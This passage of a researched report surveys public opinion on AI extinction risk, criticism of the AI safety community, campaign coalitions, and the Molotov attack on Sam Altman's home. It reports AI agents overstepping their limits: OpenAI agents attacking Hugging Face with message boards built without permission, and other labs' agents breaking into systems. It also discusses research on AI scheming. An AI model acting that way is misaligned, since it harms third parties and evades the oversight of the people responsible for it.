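A longer argument can also change beliefs, at least among people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The speaker, Nate Soares, heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. He spent about 13 minutes summarising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions.

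About 180 people attended the event, and 89 answered the survey both before and after it. They chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

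| How much people said they already knew | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed most, perhaps because they were hearing the arguments for the first time. The self-described experts were the only group whose average fell, but just two of them changed their answers. People reported their prior knowledge only after the event, and someone who has just heard an hour of new arguments may decide they hadn't known much before.

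The audience was not representative of the public. People who go to a talk about a book with that title are likely to be worried already, and the audience's median estimate before the talk was around 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though that question didn't tell them to assume that companies would be largely unimpeded. Some of the audience may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous, and people who weren't convinced may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Soares was also assessing the effect of his own talk. Both surveys took place on the same evening, so news events can't explain the change, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of it came from his arguments.

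The event is even less informative about priorities. Before it started, 93% of the 89 people agreed with the extinction statement, and afterwards 96% did. Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares didn't ask people to rank AI against the economy or climate change, or follow up later to see whether they had done anything.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out what would make people act. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and want the public to demand rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They argue that warning of extinction is the wrong way to achieve this because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

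Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their paper is speculation from research on other subjects. They had no experiment showing that any of the three makes people reject warnings about AI. Avoiding thoughts of death can't be the whole explanation, because, as they point out, stories about children who died by suicide after using chatbots got a lot of public attention. They also wrote in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing fear of extinction, but that was before the attack on Hugging Face and before YouGov found a large rise in that fear among liberals.

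The data come from a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. A message scores well if people often choose it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from saying that every message is good.

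Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

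None of the six themes dealt directly with corporate power. The closest, inequality, did badly overall but appealed most strongly to people aged 25 to 34. AI populism may therefore be less persuasive to the general public than its prominence suggests, though three messages about inequality are a narrow test of it. One badly chosen message can also sharply lower a theme's score. A line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real anymore" lowered the average for mental health, while people picked the theme's other two messages as best about as often as worst.

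The scores also only compare the messages with one another. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages could give the same answers as someone who would never sign one. So the survey shows that people find extinction less motivating than jobs, but not that extinction puts them off. Trippenbach and colleagues did not check whether anyone acted, either. In their focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Jobs could score highest in the survey and still get fewer people to contact their representatives than a lower-scoring theme. Messages about children may be a safer choice for campaigners, since all three did about equally well.

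Campaigners can combine themes, however. Engagious, the firm that ran the dial tests with liberals and conservatives in summer 2026, recommended telling them as a single story. The story starts with current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy, then moves to the attack on Hugging Face and finally to future catastrophe. The firm reported that this worked with men and women of both ideologies.

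The story began with present harms and still persuaded people, which suggests that anger about those harms doesn't make people reject warnings of extinction. But Engagious didn't compare it with the same story in a different order, so most of the effect may have come from the attack on Hugging Face. A better test would randomly assign people to read about present harms, extinction, both or neither. The researchers could then ask everyone how likely they think extinction is and how important AI is compared with other issues, and count how many sign a real petition.

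## How do outsiders see the AI safety community?

Most of the public probably has no opinion of the AI safety community, because few people have heard of it. Its critics have strong opinions that often contradict one another. Some AI ethics scholars consider it a wealthy movement descended from eugenics, and some left-wing critics think it helps the companies it warns about. AI executives and President Trump's circle think its members are alarmists who have turned the public against a useful technology, and some academics think its science is weak. The critics are right about several facts, especially the funding, but those facts often don't support their conclusions.

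### How many people have heard of it?

Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that between 2.6% and 6.7% of American adults had heard of effective altruism, depending on how strictly it judged their answers. It had to be strict because people often claim to recognise names they don't know. If 5 people in 100 know of a movement and a tenth of the others wrongly say they do, a pollster will count about 14 people as knowing of it, two-thirds of them incorrectly.

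The estimate predates the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. He had been one of effective altruism's most famous donors, so many people may have first heard of the movement through news reports of the scandal.

Opinion of AI safety is harder to measure because the name is ambiguous. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a simple definition, under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts, but notes that people in the field often talk about AI safety in ways that don't fit it. A member of the public might take "AI safety" to mean stopping chatbots from harming children, and a poll asking whether people approve of AI safety would mostly measure their approval of safety in general.

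Most participants in the August 2026 dial tests had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face, so they probably had no views on the institutes that investigate such incidents.

### TESCREAL and the argument from ancestry

The most ambitious criticism from AI ethics is a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, and the philosopher Émile Torres. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* says that the paper tries to explain why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most kinds of mental work as well as people. Gebru and Torres blame seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

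- transhumanism, which wants to use technology to improve human bodies and minds
- extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the belief that machines smarter than people will suddenly transform the world
- cosmism, which hopes that people will spread through space and merge with machines
- rationalism, here meaning an internet community that tries to reason better and meets on the forum LessWrong
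- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a priority because so many people could live in it

Gebru and Torres start their argument with eugenics, the attempt to "improve" the population by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a leading eugenicist. Gebru and Torres argue that the later ideologies shared members and donors with transhumanism and took over some of its values, such as its high regard for intelligence. They say followers of these ideologies see AGI as the way to a technological utopia, and that companies pursuing it harm marginalised people while using the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly.

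The history is relevant to who has power over AI, but bad origins don't make an idea false. Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, and Ronald Fisher, who popularised the P value, were both eugenicists. Scientists, including those who study racism, still use both tools.

The intellectual origins of an argument can, however, suggest which assumptions to check. Longtermism is an obvious one, since someone who cares mainly about trillions of future people might neglect those alive today. We can test how much it matters by removing it from the argument about extinction. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at over 10%. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Hubinger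 may be badly wrong about the probability, but he doesn't need longtermism to conclude that the danger is urgent.

The result is different if the risk is tiny. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than malaria causes every year. Someone who would still put AI first at those odds must be counting the lives of future generations or something similar, so Gebru and Torres's criticism would apply.

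The seven ideologies also don't predict what a person wants to do about AI. Dario Amodei runs a company that builds it and Nate Soares wants companies to stop, though both come from the same circles. Globaia's summary of the paper adds that many people associated with these ideologies don't hold all the views, and that the paper's claim is about what drives the race to build AGI. Using the paper to dismiss people who want to end that race goes beyond this claim.

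Some of what Gebru and Torres describe still exists. LessWrong hosts posts about transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who spends time with AI researchers in Silicon Valley, told Qureshi about a man who thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than people do. She didn't think the belief was common at the AI companies, but said it made talking about safety much harder.

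### Do they serve the companies?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Transformer that people regularly call him a useful idiot running interference for Big Tech. The accusation is usually that talk of superintelligence advertises AI companies' products or distracts people from the harm those companies do. He can't answer it by pointing out that he works for a university, because his critics are accusing him of helping the companies unknowingly, not of being paid by them.

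Other people in the field do have financial ties that critics can point to. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, is closely linked to effective altruism and is the main funder of *Transformer*. In an article on the field's insularity, *Transformer* reported that Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what the grant-maker calls "navigating transformative AI". Donors also have ties to AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Bankman-Fried's businesses invested about $500 million in the company the next year.

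The same small group of people also moves between the companies, the charities and the government. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had a founder and several researchers who came from the leading companies, and it had also hired from organisations linked to effective altruism. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which was founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR was also one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. Its report embarrassed OpenAI, which is some evidence of independence, but a reader who knew only about the connections might reasonably have expected a gentler report.

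These ties don't all create the same bias. A donor who fears extinction may prefer to fund researchers who find alarming things, while a company selling AI may prefer reassuring results. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. Someone who moves from a charity worried about extinction to an AI company therefore faces a different pressure. Early donors also had few competitors, because American government agencies showed little interest in this research.

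The left's suspicion has some support from within the field. *What just happened?*, an essay by someone familiar with the community, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in making AI more capable over the previous decade. It says their "pragmatic" approach helped the three leading companies pursue AGI in the name of safety. The best-known example of alignment work that made AI more capable is training a model on human ratings of its answers. Christiano, Amodei and others developed the technique partly as safety research, and it later helped turn language models into ChatGPT.

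Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) is also hostile to the community, but for nearly opposite reasons. It says that the "AI Doomers" inspired the founding of OpenAI and its main rivals by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful. It warns that they are now having the same effect on Western governments.

Whether this amounts to serving the companies depends on what would have happened otherwise. If others would have built the same systems a few months later and with less care, safety researchers did little harm by joining in and may have done some good. If their work brought powerful AI forward by years, they made the problem they feared more urgent. No one can test which of these is true. Some researchers do leave the companies. In the days after Jacob Coxon resigned, two more, one from Anthropic and one from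 Google DeepMind, said they were leaving to work for METR.

### Weak science

For a long time, many machine learning academics ignored the AI safety community. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them thought it "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

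Safety researchers often didn't publish where academics would read their work. Many posted it on LessWrong instead of submitting it to journals and conferences, where other experts review papers before publication. In 2023 Krueger listed the excuses they gave him: they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, and they were too busy.

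Some safety researchers had a better reason for skipping peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which is like "three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science also works badly, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Researchers of every kind now post papers online before anyone has reviewed them, so it is unfair to single out safety researchers for this. But most other researchers also submit their papers to critics who don't already agree with them.

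A more specific complaint is about research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. In a paper that Transformer quotes, researchers compared this work with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted their animals to succeed, relied on striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of Nim's signs imitated what a teacher had just done.

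An AI may appear to scheme because the experimenter's instructions invite it to. Critics noted that most of the alarming papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected superintelligence soon. The critics wanted better experiments because they took scheming seriously.

The Hugging Face attack is a partial answer to this criticism. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company even though nobody had set up a story to tempt them into it. About 1,200 agents took part, using message boards they had built without permission. The attack is much better evidence than any staged chatbot conversation that agents can do serious damage nobody asked for. It doesn't show that more advanced agents would try to kill people, and the critics' request for controls is as reasonable as before.

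Academic opinion had begun to change before the attack. Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. This interest doesn't show that the research has improved, since students also choose fields for jobs and money.

### What researchers found when they studied the community

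*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) studies how people come to share the community's beliefs. It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge, and looks at four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

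Ahmed and colleagues describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides on a career reducing risks from AI, and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads papers on the forums about making the models safer. Each of these activities could reinforce the others. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon makes a career in safety seem urgent, people who choose that career write more papers and forecasts, and prizes attract newcomers who learn the same ideas. Members then take these ideas to companies, universities and policy organisations.

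Ahmed is blunter in the podcast *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*. Its summary describes a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency" and says much of the field is rooted in American hostility to China, especially the fear that China will build AGI first.

Ahmed and colleagues' description of how members of the AI safety community recruit and encourage one another seems accurate, but it would fit almost any successful research field. Climate science, for example, also has conferences, prizes and young people alarmed about the problem. Showing that AI safety is unusually closed would require comparing it with other fields, and Ahmed and colleagues say they didn't study parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth.

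Some people who worry about AI safety say that careful American companies must stay ahead of China, but in September 2026 the people using China as an argument were mostly opponents of a slowdown. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted international coordination.

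Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist completing a doctorate at Yale, has done fieldwork with people who build AI in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NYU's page *Spencer Kaplan*, these researchers and developers often describe their own systems as beyond comprehension and control. Kaplan is studying how they try to manage the systems with methods from the human sciences and worker management. He isn't assessing whether their fears are correct. But if they talk this way to an anthropologist, they are less likely to have invented the fear for customers.

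Outsiders can easily confuse Kaplan's builders with the campaigners outside their offices, since the press calls both "AI safety". Groups that want to stop AI development regularly protested outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026). It is fair to say that a safety researcher at OpenAI works for the companies, but absurd to say it of these protesters. The description "they want to stop AI" fits the protesters much better.

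AI safety researchers also disagree about what work is worth doing. Some study mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to work out how a model produces its answers from the numbers inside it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in this work "misguided" and attributed it partly to Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Palladium says that people worried about extinction switched from the name "AI safety" to "AI alignment" when others began using the first name for smaller concerns, and that others then did the same with the second.

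### "Doomers"

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's political strategy, is probably the industry's most prominent critic of "doomers". Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes how Lehane became known for the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" while working in the Clinton White House. It also describes his work for the cryptocurrency industry, whose campaign money helped defeat its opponents in the 2024 elections.

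In April 2026 Lehane complained that two extremes had taken over the debate. One promised that everyone would live by the beach and paint watercolours, while the "Doomers" had "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity" (TechRadar, *'This is not fun and games…'*). He also blamed his own industry for extreme predictions that hadn't come true, and said it needed to explain better how AI would help ordinary families.

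Warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe may have added to the rise in concern in 2023, but polls don't support the idea that they are the main reason for the backlash against generative AI. Artists and opponents of data centres mostly have other grievances.

In September, when Altman and Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump's adviser David Sacks told them to "go ahead" and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He said their motives weren't purely altruistic, because they could face enormous claims for damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. In making that criticism, he accepted at least part of their warning, since they would have to worry about such claims only if a serious attack was possible.

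On 13 September, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising dangers that wouldn't happen. The next day he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He ended with a warning to "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump had recast the safety debate in "starkly personal terms". A week later, Trump said that robots wouldn't be attacking people any time soon and mocked people who had predicted "We'll all be dead", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

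According to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), Trump boasted that the government had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, so he wasn't claiming that every AI company was harmless. He also described people who fear extinction and people who oppose a data centre near their home as part of the same conspiracy, though polls suggest that the two groups have largely different reasons.

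His attacks may have turned some Republicans against the people giving the warnings, which would help explain why fear of extinction grew among liberals but not conservatives.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Security guards put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police later arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. They booked him on suspicion of attempted murder and arson, according to Thubron in *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire*. Two days later, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at the house. Police arrested two people for that, but Thubron's account doesn't connect them with the first suspect or with views on AI.

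The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes six long posts that the first suspect published online between January and March. In one, he warned that AI could destroy humanity, blamed "a few insecure men at the top" and praised warriors who are willing to kill for their ideas. In December he had written on the chat server of the campaign group PauseAI that "it's time to actually act". A moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned.

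The family of the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home said he had mental health problems that had strongly influenced him, according to Spider's Web's *OpenAI po ataku na Altmana* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that more details about his mental health came out at a court hearing in July.

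Altman initially blamed rhetoric for the Molotov attack. In a blog post that night, he mentioned a recent "incendiary article" about him and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", as quoted in Business Today's *Sam Altman shares family photo after Molotov attack*. The *New Yorker* had published a long article about him that week. In the same post, he called fear of AI justified and asked everyone to calm down.

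Lehane criticized campaigners more directly, saying that some of the discussion of AI was irresponsible and that spreading such ideas had consequences. He also thought it significant that PauseAI had deleted some of the man's messages.

PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect wasn't one of its activists. He had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. It said a moderator had begun deleting them as part of the normal banning process, then stopped after realising investigators might need them. PauseAI also argued that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely, because frightened people with no such campaign to join may act alone. Another group, Stop AI, said it did not "condone any violence whatsoever", according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home*.

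Critics of the campaigners have a point that if you tell people a handful of executives are about to kill everyone, a few may conclude that violence is self-defence. The suspect's posts come close to that reasoning. But the belief can't be enough by itself. A few weeks later, more than a quarter of American voters told The Argument that AI was likely to cause extinction, and almost none of those tens of millions of people have attacked anyone. It would also be strange to stop describing a real danger because one person reacted criminally, although campaigners can criticise decisions without calling individuals murderers.

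The industry's side may have produced some violent language too. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the industry watchdog Tyler Johnston linked an account called "John Doomer" to Build American AI, a sister group of Leading the Future, which is an industry-backed fund that campaigns against politicians who regulate AI. Two weeks before the attack, the account had answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle. People associated with the fund later blamed this kind of language for the attacks on Altman. Nothing suggests that the suspect saw the post, but some people may have based their idea of doomers on an account that doomers didn't run.

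No poll seems to have compared opinions of safety campaigners before and after the attack. The closest evidence is that support for more AI regulation hardly changed between Annenberg's surveys before and after the attack. Support would probably have fallen if the attack had badly damaged the campaigners' cause. But people can want regulation without liking PauseAI, and most had presumably never heard of it.

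### After the incidents and resignations

The clearest change in the autumn of 2026 was in part of the left-wing press. In February, *Transformer* had quoted *The Nation* as saying that AI "knows" things only as a calculator does. On 14 September, the same magazine published an article in which Futrelle told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

Futrelle's reasons were mainly the summer's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's agents, and one by OpenAI's agents at RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers. He also took safety researchers seriously. He quoted Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and felt that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". A year earlier, a writer in a left-wing magazine might well have mocked that claim.

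Other critics didn't change their views. Lennard (2026) published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* on the same day as Futrelle's article, and argued that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) put quotation marks around "AI researcher" when describing Coxon and pointed out that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. (Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI.) Bode argued that the deadlier problem was that the American agencies meant to protect the public no longer function.

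These writers disagree about the danger more than about what to do. Aronoff wrote in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (October 2026) that chief executives benefit when people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. Futrelle wanted regulation too. The anger in all of these articles is mostly about executives and the coverage they get, so a reader could agree with them all and still have no opinion of a researcher at METR.

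Conservative commentary was similarly slow to change. *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (Bolt, 2026) presented Trump's response as a defence of American leadership and free markets. But Senator Ted Cruz took up the subject after Coxon resigned, and Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with the companies two weeks after calling the warnings part of a conspiracy.

A few magazine articles and politicians' statements are not enough to show what the public thinks. Coxon's resignation post got more than 100 million views in a day, according to Obsolete, far more attention than the AI safety community's own institutes normally get. Many of those readers will have first heard the community's arguments from a man who had just given up his job at an AI company, and they could take him seriously without having heard of effective altruism, LessWrong or PauseAI.

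## What happens when safety campaigners and other opponents of AI work together?

Since 2024, AI safety campaigners have repeatedly worked with actors, trade unions, churches and politicians who have other complaints about AI. The partners agree most easily on general demands, such as keeping humans in control. Their alliances have attracted famous supporters and several members of Congress, but most of the restrictions that have become law address only one partner's complaint.

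### Hollywood and SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that aimed to stop AI from causing a disaster such as a severe cyberattack or a pandemic. It would have required the largest developers to adopt safeguards of their own choosing, share their safety plans with the state's attorney general, and be able to shut their models down. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

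The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill even though it did nothing in particular for performers. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* reports that the union had never before backed an AI bill that wasn't directly about its own industry. More than 125 entertainment figures then published a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They included Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and Shonda Rhimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024).

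Some of them became involved because of their own grievances. Jason George, who helped negotiate the end of the 2023 actors' strike, called actors "the canaries in the coal mine" because they had seen early how much AI would change. The comedian Adam Conover supported the bill, though he thought much of the talk about a robot uprising was marketing. He believed the industry's billionaires were creating real risks and doing too little about them. So people who think the companies exaggerate AI's powers can still support a law meant to prevent catastrophe if it restrains companies they distrust.

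Other supporters included service workers, ironworkers, the National Organization for Women, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*. Elon Musk also backed the bill. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it, mainly because they thought it would hold back innovation. One industry group released an AI-generated rock song against the bill.

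Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model. Senator Scott Wiener's office replied that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions, only voluntary promises that nobody could enforce.

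The week before the Hollywood letter, Newsom had signed two bills that protect performers from unauthorised digital copies. Someone in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that some of them suspected him of using those bills to distract from the veto he was planning. He went on to veto the bill about catastrophic risk that the actors had wanted. Wiener tried again the next year with a weaker bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

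### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the statement on superintelligence that Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt signed. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists other signatories, including evangelical leaders, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The institute also recruited the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, hoping to reach President Trump's supporters.

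People could sign the statement without disliking generative AI. The musician will.i.am signed even though he uses AI to make music, and the statement's introduction mentions the health and prosperity that AI tools could bring. This helps explain why such a wide range of people supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute had collected 71,390 signatures by July 2026, more than twice as many as for its 2023 pause letter.

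The institute's polling found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% preferred the status quo, according to the forum post *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*. But people who support a ban may disagree about when it should end. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it wasn't really a ban, just a demand for adequate safety measures. Someone who wants a permanent ban because they think superintelligence could never be safe could sign the same statement.

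No government has adopted the ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti nonetheless cites the statement as a sign of political momentum. Miotti runs ControlAI, a campaign group that has given members of Congress from both parties a draft bill banning superintelligence. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced what Miotti calls the world's first such bill, with support from several parties. However, introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and Miotti has an interest in presenting the campaign as a success.

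### A longer list of demands

In March 2026 the institute helped produce a much longer document, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that it has 34 principles and that its demands include labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. SAG-AFTRA, a large teachers' union and several faith organisations signed it. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, alongside PauseAI.

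The demands are easier to connect with everyday grievances than a ban on superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet. An illustrator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy may still want labels on AI pictures. The institute also spent $8 million on advertisements telling voters in five states to "Protect What's Human". Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House accused the institute of doomerism that would slow innovation and help China, as they had when its aims were narrower.

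The Center for AI Safety has tried a similar combination with popular online video makers, including Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. Their campaign, *#TeamHuman*, asks people to support a global slowdown through international agreements. The campaigners argue on their website that AI is developing too quickly for people to control, but they also ask how much of the internet has to be fake and how many artists must compete with "copies of themselves". They say the video makers have more than 300 million subscribers in total. That figure presumably counts people more than once if they follow several channels, and subscribers may not agree with the campaign or even have heard of it.

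Its organisers plan to give the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. American supporters enter a postcode so that their own representative learns they signed, and a constituent's signature should matter more to a politician than a celebrity's.

### Bernie Sanders and his critics on the left

Senator Bernie Sanders had long criticised the rich before he took up the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In a speech in late 2025 he mostly attacked billionaires' control of AI and warned of mass unemployment, according to Common Dreams' *‘Who Will Be in Charge?’*. He was the first member of Congress to call for a halt to data centre construction. In late April 2026 he hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". The speakers were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Montreal AI professor David Krueger, and the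 Chinese experts Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Sanders said that the richest people in the world were building a runaway train with no brakes, and he wanted a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con*, and Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher, watched recordings of the panel for *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast (Bender and Hanna, 2026). All three were dismayed that a politician they otherwise admired had adopted the argument. Hanna complained that he mentioned data centres and workers only in passing and spent most of his time on the imagined future. Maréchal had been impressed by an event he held with union leaders a few weeks before, where he focused on how AI could weaken workers.

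Their main objection concerned responsibility. Maréchal argued that the panel blamed a future machine for harm that people would cause by building, using and profiting from it, and pointed out that nobody talks about nuclear weapons as if the bombs made decisions. Tegmark, for example, told the audience to go to the zoo and see whether the smartest species was inside the cages. Hanna and Bender replied that intelligence isn't what leads one species to dominate another, and that bacteria and viruses can kill us too. This is a good criticism of the zoo comparison, but it isn't reassuring, because it means that something can be deadly without being intelligent.

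The charge applies less to Sanders, because the runaway train he describes has people building it. He asks the government to stop them, and someone could support that for the reasons Maréchal gives.

Bender also thought nuclear treaties were a poor comparison, because they restrict governments, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrict companies. The difference is real, but treaties can restrict companies too. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member countries to stop private companies from making chemical weapons.

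Maréchal explained the alliance as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In her view, Sanders dislikes the technology industry and effective altruists are quarrelling with its right wing, so the two sides mistake each other for friends. She also said that effective altruists' donations to think tanks and election campaigns give people in Washington a reason to be friendly to them. Her claim that an overwhelming scientific consensus rejected the danger is less well supported, since most of the AI experts in Severin Field's survey took catastrophic risks seriously.

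The podcast was recorded two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the three judged the argument without the best evidence for it. Sanders also continued to pursue economic issues afterwards, introducing a bill in June to tax the shares of the largest AI companies and put the money into a public fund.

### The Pro-Human Assembly and the bill to ban superintelligence

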